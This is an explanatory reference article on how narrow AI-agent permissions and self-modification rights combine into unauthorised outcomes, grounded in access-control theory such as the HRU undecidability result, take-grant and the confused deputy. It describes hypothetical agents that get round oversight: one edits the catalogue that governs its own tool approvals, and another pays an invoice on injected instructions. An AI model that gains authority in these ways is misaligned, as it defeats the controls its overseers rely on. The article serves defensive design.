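# How Narrow Self-Modification Permissions Fail When Combined

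## What permissions, self-modification and composition mean

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools. It can read files, run programs, send messages or buy things, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Many agents can also change parts of themselves. They save notes for later sessions, write new procedures and install tools, and in some research systems they rewrite their own code or retrain their own model. The people who run such agents limit them with permissions, usually keeping each one narrow and having software check every use. Narrow permissions can still combine to produce an outcome that nobody authorised. Computer security researchers have dealt with similar problems since the 1970s, and researchers have looked for them in language-model agents in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

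### Agents, permissions and effects

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition of a harness, which requires four parts to be present while the agent works: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the text the model can see; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. At least one control must work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A program that blocks file deletion meets this condition, but an instruction telling the model not to delete files does not.

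The model only produces text, including requests to use a tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as reasoning and the harness as executing. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that, for security, this means the model's output is an input to the decision about what to allow, never the decision itself. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts permissions and sandboxing (confining a program to a fenced-off part of the machine) among the parts of the harness. So an agent that can edit its harness may also be able to edit whatever enforces its permissions.

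A permission is a rule that allows a stated kind of action on a stated resource. In Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, for example, a permission rule allows a tool call, denies it or refers it to the user, depending on the tool's name and a pattern in the arguments, according to Anthropic's glossary. The harness checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches.

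A rule like this is a local check, a decision about a single action in isolation. The global policy is what the user authorised for the whole run, or for the agent's whole lifetime. Users seldom write this policy down. Someone who types "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, as Surapani and colleagues point out, and software cannot check an action against a goal without much interpretation.

Users mostly care about effects, meaning what an action changes or discloses outside the agent, rather than what the agent requested. Effects can extend beyond what permissions cover. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to things it can reach directly, from authority, which also covers what it can bring about through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of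 the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. An administrator can look up permissions in a table, but must also know how Alice behaves to determine Bob's authority.

Much of the rest of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so combinations were part of the case for the principle from the start. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and thought the difference was enormous. The difference matters here because a set of permissions may carry a great deal of authority even when each one is as small as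 possible.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every protected object. The equivalent for agents is that every action with a protected effect passes through a monitor, a component that inspects actions and can block them. The US standards agency NIST, in the control text reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, calls for such a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it whenever authority changes, which applies directly to agents that change over time.

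Attenuation means narrowing authority when one party delegates it to another. The delegator can narrow it by scope, time, resource or kind of action. A delegate may receive at most the authority its delegator holds.

Complete mediation and attenuation are both worth having, but neither limits the combined total of separately permitted actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent authorized to buy one item. It delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one item, so neither delegate has more authority than its parent had. A monitor that checks each purchase separately approves both, and the user ends up with two items.

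### What counts as self-modification

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. An action counts as self-modification if it changes something that will shape the agent's later actions: its memory, skills (stored procedures it loads when they seem relevant), instructions, tools, settings, code or model weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) groups the changeable parts of a single agent into four categories: the model's parameters, its prompts and memory, its tools and skills, and its architecture. It reserves the term "self-evolving" for systems that use some measure of success to guide their changes, keep those changes across sessions, and decide on them without a human approving each step. An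 agent that only appends every conversation to a memory file does not meet that definition. The wider definition of self-modification is more useful for permissions, because an appended note can steer a later session as well as a carefully selected one can.

The mildest case in wide use is probably Claude Code's auto memory. The agent writes notes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index at the start of every session. Permission to write this text file is therefore also permission to write part of the input to every later session on the same project. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store an item from "activation authority", the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. The paper notes that the same content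 may be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once the agent has compiled it into a workflow rule.

There are good reasons to think a narrow permission to self-modify is safe. People can inspect a small change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) gives the example of SHARP, a system for financial trading agents that may revise only a structured rubric. People can audit the rubric, compare it with the previous version and roll it back. Many changes to text are also reversible, though Lin and colleagues note that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. And when an agent builds new procedures only from approved tools, it seems natural to assume that the procedures cannot do anything the approval did not cover.

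These reasons have limits. Restoring an agent's files does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, and Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access cannot take back information a recipient already has. The larger problem is that under some policies, though not all, steps that are each acceptable can combine into an unacceptable whole.

Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the actions an agent takes, in order. Let c(a) = 1 if the local check passes action a, and let P be the set of action sequences that the global policy permits. A composition failure is a sequence outside P in which c(aᵢ) = 1 for every i. Local checks are enough only if every sequence of actions that pass them lies in P. A monitor can enforce "Never delete a file in this folder" by refusing each deletion, but "Never hold more than ten tools" needs more than a local check, because whether an addition breaks the limit depends on how many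 tools the agent already holds. Zhou and Zhang similarly require that the approved policy allow every effect an implementation allows. They add that for policies about order or running totals, the comparison must cover whole execution histories.

### An office assistant with three permissions

Suppose an office manager sets up an assistant to help with invoices. The assistant may read one folder, edit its own notes, and add one tool a week from a catalogue of tools the manager has approved. The manager also has some expectations that aren't in the settings. The assistant should stay small enough for one person to keep track of, say ten tools. The contents of the invoices should stay in the office, and only the manager should decide which tools are fit for use. When the assistant requests a tool, the harness allows the addition if the tool is in the catalogue and a week has passed since the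 last one was added.

After a year the assistant has 52 tools. This is accumulation, in which small amounts add up. The permission limits how fast the assistant adds tools but not how many it can have, and nobody ever decided that it should go from ten tools to eleven. Surapani and colleagues call this kind of growth tool-set drift, and they recommend that adding a tool should trigger a fresh approval or a new scope for the agent. The supply of tools is unlikely to run out, since a study they cite counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services.

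Combination, in which separate abilities join, takes much less time. The assistant can read the invoice folder from the first day. In its third week, it adds a mail sender, which the manager approved for sending payment reminders. The folder's contents can now leave the office, although the manager had a good reason for each permission. Surapani and colleagues use nearly the same example, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where no rule forbids either operation by itself.

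The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Fifty-two tools take 52 reviews, but they form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 groups of three. Most of these combinations are surely harmless, and nobody would want to examine them all, but reviewing tools one at a time examines none of them. A combination can matter even if no data is sent outside. An assistant with access to calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that none of those sources disclosed on its own. Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of inference as an authorization problem in its own right.

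Now suppose the catalogue is a shared spreadsheet, and one of the approved tools edits shared spreadsheets. The assistant helpfully corrects an outdated entry. Some weeks later it adds a row for a new tool. At the next weekly check, the harness finds that tool in the catalogue and allows it. This is rule change, in which an allowed change alters what the harness will allow next. The checking code is unchanged and still works, but the assistant now controls the list the code consults, so the manager's approval no longer limits which tools the harness allows.

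Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access file X, one should check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. For some sets of rules, no algorithm can determine whether a user could ever gain access.

Accumulation, combination and rule change are this reference's own categories, not an established taxonomy, and real cases overlap. The rule change above, for example, began as a combination of a spreadsheet editor and a catalogue that was itself a spreadsheet. The categories are useful because their remedies differ. A running count of tools would have stopped the assistant at ten, but it would not have prevented the problem with the mail sender in week three. That problem calls for some control on where data from the folder can go. The catalogue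 needed to be entirely out of the assistant's reach. Claude Code offers roughly this last kind of protection through what Anthropic calls managed settings, which an organisation imposes and which user and project settings cannot override.

### Faults that resemble composition failure

Some permissions are too broad on their own. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On ordinary operating systems, it runs with all of the user's rights and could search the user's email. A single excessive permission makes this harm possible, and narrowing that permission prevents it.

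The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. On the "least authority" reading of least privilege, holding a file reader and a mail sender together also counts as excessive privilege. A workable test is whether limiting each permission to what its own task needs would have prevented the harm. For the office assistant it probably would not have, because summaries require access to the folder and reminders require the ability to send mail. The manager could restrict what a reminder may contain, but would think to do so only after noticing that the same assistant reads the invoices.

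A software bug is also different from a composition failure. If the catalogue lookup accepted a misspelt name and so admitted an unlisted tool, the check would have given the wrong answer, and a programmer could fix it by making it meet its specification. In a composition failure, every check already meets its specification. Zhou and Zhang describe a case that falls between the two. A user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. When the system issues a credential, however, it reduces the restriction to a general permission to send mail. The mail service then validates the credential correctly and would deliver to Bob as well as to Alice. One could fairly call the step that issues the credential buggy, but a test of the mail service alone would not reveal the problem.

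When an agent does something its user never asked for, people most often suspect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorization, because the agent uses the user's authority to carry out instructions from content that has none. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a request for a side effect such as a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Zhou and Zhang's principle is that a retrieved document may inform a decision but cannot grant authority. To apply it, a harness needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data or instruction came from.

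Injection is one way that permitted actions can form a harmful sequence. Even if a filter caught every injected instruction, the office assistant would still have its 52 tools, its mail sender and its editable catalogue. It could still misread a request to "send the supplier what we have" and mail out the whole folder. Some evidence suggests that self-modification can also go wrong without an attacker. Chen and colleagues cite work in which agents' experience from benign tasks made them less safe, both on the web and in embodied settings.

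## Whether a set of rights can grow into a forbidden one

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, formalised Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever access file X, and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. Later researchers found useful systems for which a computer can answer it quickly. Whether a system is one of these depends on its rules for changing rights, and it is hard to tell by reading those rules one at a time. Sandhu (1991), in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model*, wrote that the changes a set of rules authorises "may appear innocent enough in isolation" and still have an undesirable cumulative effect.

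### The access matrix and the commands that change it

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. Each row belongs to a subject, which is anything that acts, such as a user, a running program or an agent. Each column belongs to an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. One program can have rights over another, so every subject is also an object with its own column. In symbols, a configuration is a triple (S, O, P), where S is the set of subjects, O is the set of objects (with S ⊆ O), and P[s, o] is the set of rights that s has to o, drawn from a finite set R. Purdue University's *Formalizing Access Matrices* traces the idea to Butler Lampson in 1971.

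Harrison and colleagues added a precise account of how the matrix changes. It changes only through commands, each with a condition and a body. The condition tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells; it cannot test whether a right is absent. If the condition holds, the body runs a fixed list of operations drawn from six primitives: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject, and destroy an object. Commands contain no loops or branches and cannot call one another. In the paper's running example, a process that creates a file becomes its owner, and an owner may give any other process the right to read, write or execute the file. Using four commands, a process called Sam creates the files Code and Data and lets another process, Joe, execute Code and read Data.

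A command leaks a right r when it enters r into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting configuration is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands leads to a leak of r, and safe otherwise. Many leaks in this sense are intentional. For example, Sam leaks the read right by letting Joe read Data. Before giving a right away, an owner wants to know whether it can then be passed to someone unauthorised. The most familiar form of the safety question, given in Sandhu's *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (1992), is whether the system can reach a state in which a particular subject has a particular right to a particular object.

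Whether a set of rights can grow into a forbidden one depends on who might act. An owner can always give others access to a file, so a test that counted the owner's actions would nearly always report a danger. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before running the test. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, point out that this removes too much, because a trusted subject that never starts a change can still serve as an intermediary in someone else's. They keep trusted subjects in the matrix and leave out only the changes those subjects would start.

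### Two harmless commands that leak a right together

Suppose the office assistant now works with a second agent, a mailer that sends payment reminders. The assistant may read the invoices and owns a file of notes. The mailer has no rights to either file, and the manager wants it never to read the invoices. Leaving out the columns for the two agents themselves, which are empty, the matrix looks like this:

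| | Invoices | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | read | own |
| **Mailer** | | |

The system has two commands:

```
command SHARE(x, y, n)
  if own in (x, n)
  then enter member into (y, n)

command LINK(x, y, n, f)
  if own in (x, n) and member in (y, n) and read in (x, f)
  then enter read into (y, f)
```

SHARE lets the owner of some notes add a collaborator. LINK lets a collaborator open any file that the owner can read, so that links in the notes work for everyone. An office might reasonably want either one. With SHARE alone the read right cannot leak, because SHARE enters only the member right. With LINK alone it cannot leak either, because nobody is a member and the condition always fails. With both, the assistant can run SHARE(assistant, mailer, notes) and then LINK(assistant, mailer, notes, invoices), which produces this matrix:

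| | Invoices | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | read | own |
| **Mailer** | read | member |

Both commands worked as intended. A reviewer would find the problem only by tracing what the two commands can do together from the starting matrix, which takes about a minute in a system this small. No general method exists for finding such problems once commands can create new subjects and carry out several operations at a time.

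### Why no algorithm settles every case

The proof relies on Turing machines, which are idealised computers. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state, and which way to move the head. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm for finding leaks would be able to tell this for every machine.

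They store the tape in the matrix. Each cell the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject has the own right to the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Symbols and states become rights. If cell 3 holds the symbol Y, then subject s₃ has the right Y to itself. If the machine is in state q with its head on cell 2, then s₂ has the right q to itself. The last subject also has a right called end. A tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the head on the second cell, becomes:

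| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | | |
| **s₂** | | X, q | own | |
| **s₃** | | | Y | own |
| **s₄** | | | | Z, end |

Each line of the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, on reading X, the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command takes two subjects, s and s′. It checks that s owns s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X to itself. It then replaces q and X in that cell with Y, and adds p to the cell that holds s's rights to itself. In the matrix above, s₁ ends up with W and p, and s₂ with Y. A move to the right works the same way, except at the end of the tape, where the command creates a new subject, gives it a blank symbol, the new state and the end right, and makes the old last subject its owner.

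The system starts with one subject, which holds the rights that stand for the machine's initial state and a blank, plus the end right. The matrix always contains exactly one right that stands for a state, so at most one command can run at any time, and the matrix follows only the machine's steps. The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state, so no general test for leaks can exist. Tripunitara and Li noticed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that a machine which starts in its final state halts without any leak, so that case needs a separate check.

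None of these commands looks dangerous, because each tests at most three rights and changes only a few cells. Harrison and colleagues deliberately left general-purpose computation out of their model, so the programs that Sam and Joe run play no part in the result. The permission rules do all the computing, with newly created subjects serving as memory.

Writing a separate analyser for each system also fails, at least for some systems. Harrison and colleagues encoded a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other, in a single fixed set of commands. No algorithm can sort all the safe starting matrices for those commands from the unsafe ones. A program that tries every sequence of commands, shortest first, will eventually find a leak if there is one. But if there is none, the program may run forever, so a week of searching without finding a leak doesn't prove that the matrix is safe.

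### Restrictions that make the question answerable

Limiting what commands can do changes how hard it is to determine whether a set of rights can grow into a forbidden one. In the table below, "polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the matrix. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time method, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. The last two rows come from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Sandhu summarises.

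| Restriction on commands | Safety question |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| One primitive operation per command | Polynomial time for a fixed set of commands; NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| No deletion or destruction, and each condition tests one cell | Decidable |
| No deletion or destruction, and each condition tests two cells | Undecidable |

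With one operation per command, a command that creates a subject cannot also connect it to anything. Sandhu observes that this makes creation essentially useless, because nothing distinguishes one parent's children from another's. A search for a leak can therefore use one new subject in place of all of them. The remaining commands mostly enter rights into cells, and the matrix has a limited number of cells. Harrison and colleagues calculated that the shortest leaking sequence has at most g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 commands, where g is the number of rights. SHARE and LINK each perform one operation, so this limit applies to the office example. With three rights, two subjects and four objects (the two agents count as objects), the limit is 46 commands, though the actual leak takes two.

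The problem gets harder when the commands are part of the input, because even a single condition can be hard to check. Harrison and colleagues describe a command that runs only if k of its parameters are all connected to one another. Finding such a group in a large network is the clique problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

Harrison and colleagues' proof for this class contained an error that several security textbooks had reproduced before Tripunitara and Li found it. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak, since conditions test only for the presence of rights. Tripunitara and Li's counterexample has one subject, which starts with a right r to itself, and two commands, one that removes r and one that enters it. Neither command can leak r at the start, because the only cell already contains it. After the first command removes r, the second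 can enter it again, which is a leak under the paper's definition. The shortest leaking sequence therefore includes a deletion. A corrected proof allows for the few deletions, creations and destructions that may be necessary, and the problem is still NP-complete.

Few people would call it a breach when a subject regains a right it had at the start. Tripunitara and Li propose a definition called simple safety, under which a system is unsafe if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. The original proof is correct under this definition, which they think is probably the intended one. Much of the later literature had already adopted it without noting the difference.

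The other error concerned questions about one particular object. Harrison and colleagues claimed to translate these into the general question by marking the object and adding a dummy command that reacts when the right reaches it. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the translation. For example, it puts the mark in the object's own row, but an ordinary file has no row. It also fails if the object does not exist yet, or if someone destroys and recreates it. Tripunitara and Li mention configuration files as a practical case, because many programs create one when they find none. Agents face the same risk, since a settings file that is missing today may control tomorrow's session.

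Even a correct translation would not have proved undecidability, because reducing a problem to an undecidable one does not show that the original is undecidable. Tripunitara and Li reduced the problems in the other direction, answering the general question by asking about each existing object in turn and about one subject that does not exist yet. Since the general question is undecidable, the question about a single object is too. Both errors were in the supporting arguments, and the main results of 1976 stand.

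Banning the creation of subjects and objects makes the number of possible matrices finite. The office example has eight cells and three rights, which gives 24 yes-or-no entries. If nothing is created or destroyed, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible matrices. A computer could search them all, but each new subject or object multiplies the total. Harrison and colleagues warned that the limits of real machines would not make the question easy to answer.

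The question becomes easy if commands can only add rights and cannot create anything. One can apply every command that would add a right and repeat until nothing new appears. The order doesn't matter, because an added right never blocks a later command. The result is the closure of the starting matrix. The same procedure works on a list of tools that take one another's outputs as inputs. In the office example, two of the 24 entries are filled at the start, so the process stops after at most 22 additions. If commands can also create subjects, forbidding deletion is not enough to make the question easy, as the last row of the table shows.

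### Fixed rules and a fast answer

*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) observed that simple-looking protection rules may interact in extremely complex ways. It studied what one small set of rules, now known as the take-grant model, could do, rather than trying to analyse arbitrary rules. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) developed this work, and *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the rules in full.

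The model represents the matrix as a network, with an arrow from x to y carrying the rights that x has over y. If x has the special right "take" over y, x may acquire any right that y has. If x has the other special right, "grant", over y, x may give y any right that x has. A subject may also create a new subject or object, with any rights over it, and give up its own rights.

In an example from Snyder, subject a has the grant right over c, and c has the grant right over b. The grant right lets a give rights to c but not take rights from it. However, a can create an object d, with take and grant rights over it, and give c the grant right over d. Then c can grant its right over b to d, and a can take that right from d, so a right passes from c to a even though the original grant right only allowed transfers from a to c.

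Cooperating subjects can use drop boxes to pass rights along an arrow in either direction. In a network made up only of subjects, p can therefore obtain a right over q exactly when some subject already has that right and a path of take and grant arrows, followed in either direction, joins that subject to p. If p wants several rights, different subjects may supply them. The conditions are more complicated when passive objects lie on the path, because an object can't start an action. In both cases an algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

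This result also shows that unlimited creation alone does not make the question undecidable, as the undecidability proof might suggest. Take-grant allows unlimited creation, but its designers got a fast answer by using a fixed set of rules. As Sandhu notes, those rules test two cells and perform more than one operation, so the model falls outside the decidable classes previously found within Harrison and colleagues' framework.

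But the rules treat every right alike, which limits the policies they can express. A subject with the take right over a colleague can take every right the colleague has. The manager couldn't express LINK, which passes on only the right to read. An organisation also couldn't let project members share documents with one another while allowing only the project leader to show them to outsiders, which is Sandhu's example of an ordinary policy.

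The basic test is also pessimistic because it assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder therefore defines theft, in which p obtains a right although no original holder of that right ever grants it to anyone. The holder may still help in other ways, for instance if someone tricks it into granting a different right. Snyder also shows how to calculate the minimum number of subjects that must take part. The pessimistic assumption seems a sensible default for agents, since a language model may follow bad instructions without intending to conspire.

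Sandhu's models recover much of the lost expressiveness by giving every subject and object a permanent type. In the schematic protection model, a right can pass from one subject to another only if the right is marked as copyable, a link exists between the two subjects, and a filter allows that type of right to pass between subjects of those types. The security administrator sets the filters permanently at the start. A list specifies which types may create which. The safety question is decidable if that list contains no cycles, for example if assistants may create mailers but mailers may not create assistants. It remains decidable if a type may also create more of its own type, as an agent does when it starts a copy of itself, provided the creation meets a condition that Sandhu calls attenuating. With arbitrary cycles, the question is undecidable again. Sandhu shows that the decidable part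 of the model covers take-grant systems and the Bell–LaPadula model, which governs access to classified information.

The typed access matrix adds types to Harrison and colleagues' commands. It gives similar results for systems without deletion, but the decidable cases are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In a restricted version that Sandhu calls ternary, those cases can be decided in polynomial time.

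### Designing a system that has an answer

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They compared it to a known result about programming languages, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. People still write grammars and prove them unambiguous, and a standard test certifies most of the grammars that programmers use. Harrison and colleagues admitted they had no equally useful test for protection systems.

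Li and Tripunitara say this overreaction did happen. They call it a myth that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, the common arrangement in which a file's owner decides who may use it. They suggest people believed this because they equated such systems with the 1976 model. Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm that decides safety for a scheme Graham and Denning proposed in 1972, and its running time grows with the cube of the input size. The scheme lets users create any number of objects, but it has other restrictions. For example, every subject except one special root subject has exactly one owner, and chains of ownership cannot form a loop. The answer wasn't obvious in advance, and Li and Tripunitara say that proving the algorithm correct was not trivial.

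Researchers have proved similar theorems about AI agents. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in language-model agents, uses the halting problem to show that no verifier can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate a fixed set of permissions. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents that can run programs on a general-purpose computer. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program p and, if p halts, a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires predicting whether p will halt. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, the same complexity Harrison and colleagues found for systems without creation.

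Those arguments concern forecasts of what an agent will try to do. A monitor that enforces a fixed set of permissions has an easier job because it can check each action against them as the agent attempts it. It could refuse to run q without knowing whether p halts. Franco and Gershenson reply that infinitely many programs behave exactly as q does, and no algorithm can recognise them all. This is a strong objection to filters that try to spot dangerous programs by reading them, but a much weaker one to a rule that stops the mailer reading the invoices. The monitor can apply that rule by checking the attempt to open the file, without analysing the program behind it.

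The undecidability result of 1976 has a different source: the commands that change rights, which designers can control directly. Sandhu separates inert privileges, such as reading or writing a file, from control privileges, which authorise changes to the matrix. An agent that has only inert privileges cannot gain rights through its own actions. If nobody else changes the matrix either, checking the relevant cell is enough to answer the safety question. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a paper about permission prompts in coding agents, makes a similar distinction between using a right and administering it. It notes that the power to answer a prompt implicitly includes the power to administer rights.

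Many useful agents need some control privileges, such as the ability to start a helper and give it access to a file. A designer can choose commands from a family with a known algorithm for checking whether a forbidden right can arise, or add a rule that limits what any command can produce. For example, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, lets a user create a role (a named bundle of permissions) only from permissions the user already has.

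A proof of safety in any of these models covers rights but not information. The assistant can read an invoice and paste its text into a message to the mailer, as Alice did for Bob in Miller and Shapiro's example, without changing any cell of the matrix. The proof also depends on sorting privileges correctly into inert and control. The office assistant's right to edit shared spreadsheets is a control privilege because one of those spreadsheets is the catalogue of approved tools, though the right looks inert in the matrix.

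## Permitted steps that led to escalation in operating systems and cloud platforms

Designers of operating systems and cloud platforms have often misjudged which rights are harmless. In the 1970s a computing company lost its billing records because a compiler had the right to write files in its own folder. Later cases involve security labels that can change, Linux administrator rights that were broader than they looked, and cloud permissions that let people edit permissions. In most of these cases the software applied its rules correctly at every step.

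### A compiler with two sources of authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system folder, SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on the use of language features in a file in SYSX. To let it write there, the staff gave it a "home files license", which covered every file in the folder, including one that held billing information. A user learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler's license covered the folder, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

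Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and had no way to specify which one a particular write should use.

The obvious repairs don't work well. Making the compiler refuse every file in SYSX might block users with legitimate access to that folder. Making it refuse the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files there exposed, and if those were listed too, someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived. Hardy argues that the code was correct until the staff added the license. To notice the problem, a reviewer of the license would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

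Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, so a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rule for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote it down it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

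Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. The compiler would write each kind of output through the matching capability, without looking up any file names. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows how to do something similar on Unix today. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited rights, then passes the compiler the open file instead of the file's name.

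Hardy reported that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. His company built KeyKOS, a capability system, so his assessment isn't neutral. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to their existing mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

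Surapani and colleagues argue that AI agents reintroduce the problem, because the agent that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A harness could follow Hardy and give an agent references only to the resources its current task needs. This fix is probably weaker when the deputy is a language model, because the compiler's code determines in advance which capability goes with which output, while a model chooses as it runs and is influenced by whatever text it has read. A model that holds both capabilities can therefore still use the wrong one.

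### Labels that change on request

Many military systems control access by labelling data, which makes it important who can change a label. The Bell–LaPadula model, the most widely accepted basis for verifying such systems in the 1980s, gives each subject a clearance and each object a classification. A state of the system records all these levels, the access matrix, and which subjects are currently using which objects. Leaving out an exception for trusted subjects, a state is secure if three conditions hold:

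- No subject is reading an object classified above its clearance.
- No subject is reading an object at one level while writing to an object at a lower level.
- The access matrix permits every current access.

Under the model's Basic Security Theorem, a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if no action adds an access that breaks a condition and every action withdraws any existing access that would break one under the new levels.

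In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the second condition of Bell and LaPadula's security model, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the altered model. The theorem therefore shows only that a property which holds at the start and survives every step will always hold, whether or not that property is a good definition of security.

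McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then attacked the definition itself with an imaginary design, System Z. It has only one type of action. When a subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix, and grants the access. Suppose a clerk with no clearance asks to read a secret plan:

| | Before the request | After the request |
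|---|---|---|
| **Clerk's clearance** | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| **Plan's classification** | Secret | Unclassified |
| **Clerk's entry in the matrix** | none | read |
| **Current access** | none | clerk reads plan |
| **Three conditions hold** | yes | yes |

The conditions check the new access against the labels after the action, when the plan is already unclassified. Every state System Z reaches is therefore secure, even though it gives everyone access to everything. McLean concluded that an adequate definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves.

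Under McLean's own definition of a secure action, a single action may change the levels or the current accesses, but not both. It may change a level only if the current accesses would still be legitimate afterwards. This rules out System Z, but the same result may be possible in two steps. One action lowers the plan's classification while nobody is using it, and a later action opens it. McLean acknowledged this weakness and thought the new definition still allowed levels to change far too freely. The problem is worse for programs with memory, which could read a secret file, close it, lower their own current level and write what they remember to an unclassified file. An agent that keeps notes, or just keeps earlier text in view, has memory in this sense.

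Some readers defended the model by saying it implicitly included the tranquility principle, which forbids changing the level of an object in use. McLean replied that the 1976 report on the model did not mention the principle, and that one of the report's rules, written for the Multics operating system, broke it. McLean also thought a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too confining to be practical.

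Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, agreed that System Z meets the definition but denied that this was a flaw, because the model covered three aspects of security and had never claimed to cover them all. Someone who doesn't want a system to relabel everything can add a rule against it, and Bell pointed out that the 1973 first volume of the work had included the tranquility principle. Bell distinguished strong tranquility, under which the security levels of objects never change after the initial state, from weak tranquility, under which they change only when a subject authorized to change them explicitly requests it.

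Bell also described a system whose designers want mass relabelling. Forward observers carry it on their backs, and it must destroy all its sensitive information if capture is imminent. It overwrites every file and then marks the empty files unclassified. Bell wrote that many accredited systems had such a function. A modeller who finds the rule in a design should therefore ask the designer whether it is intentional.

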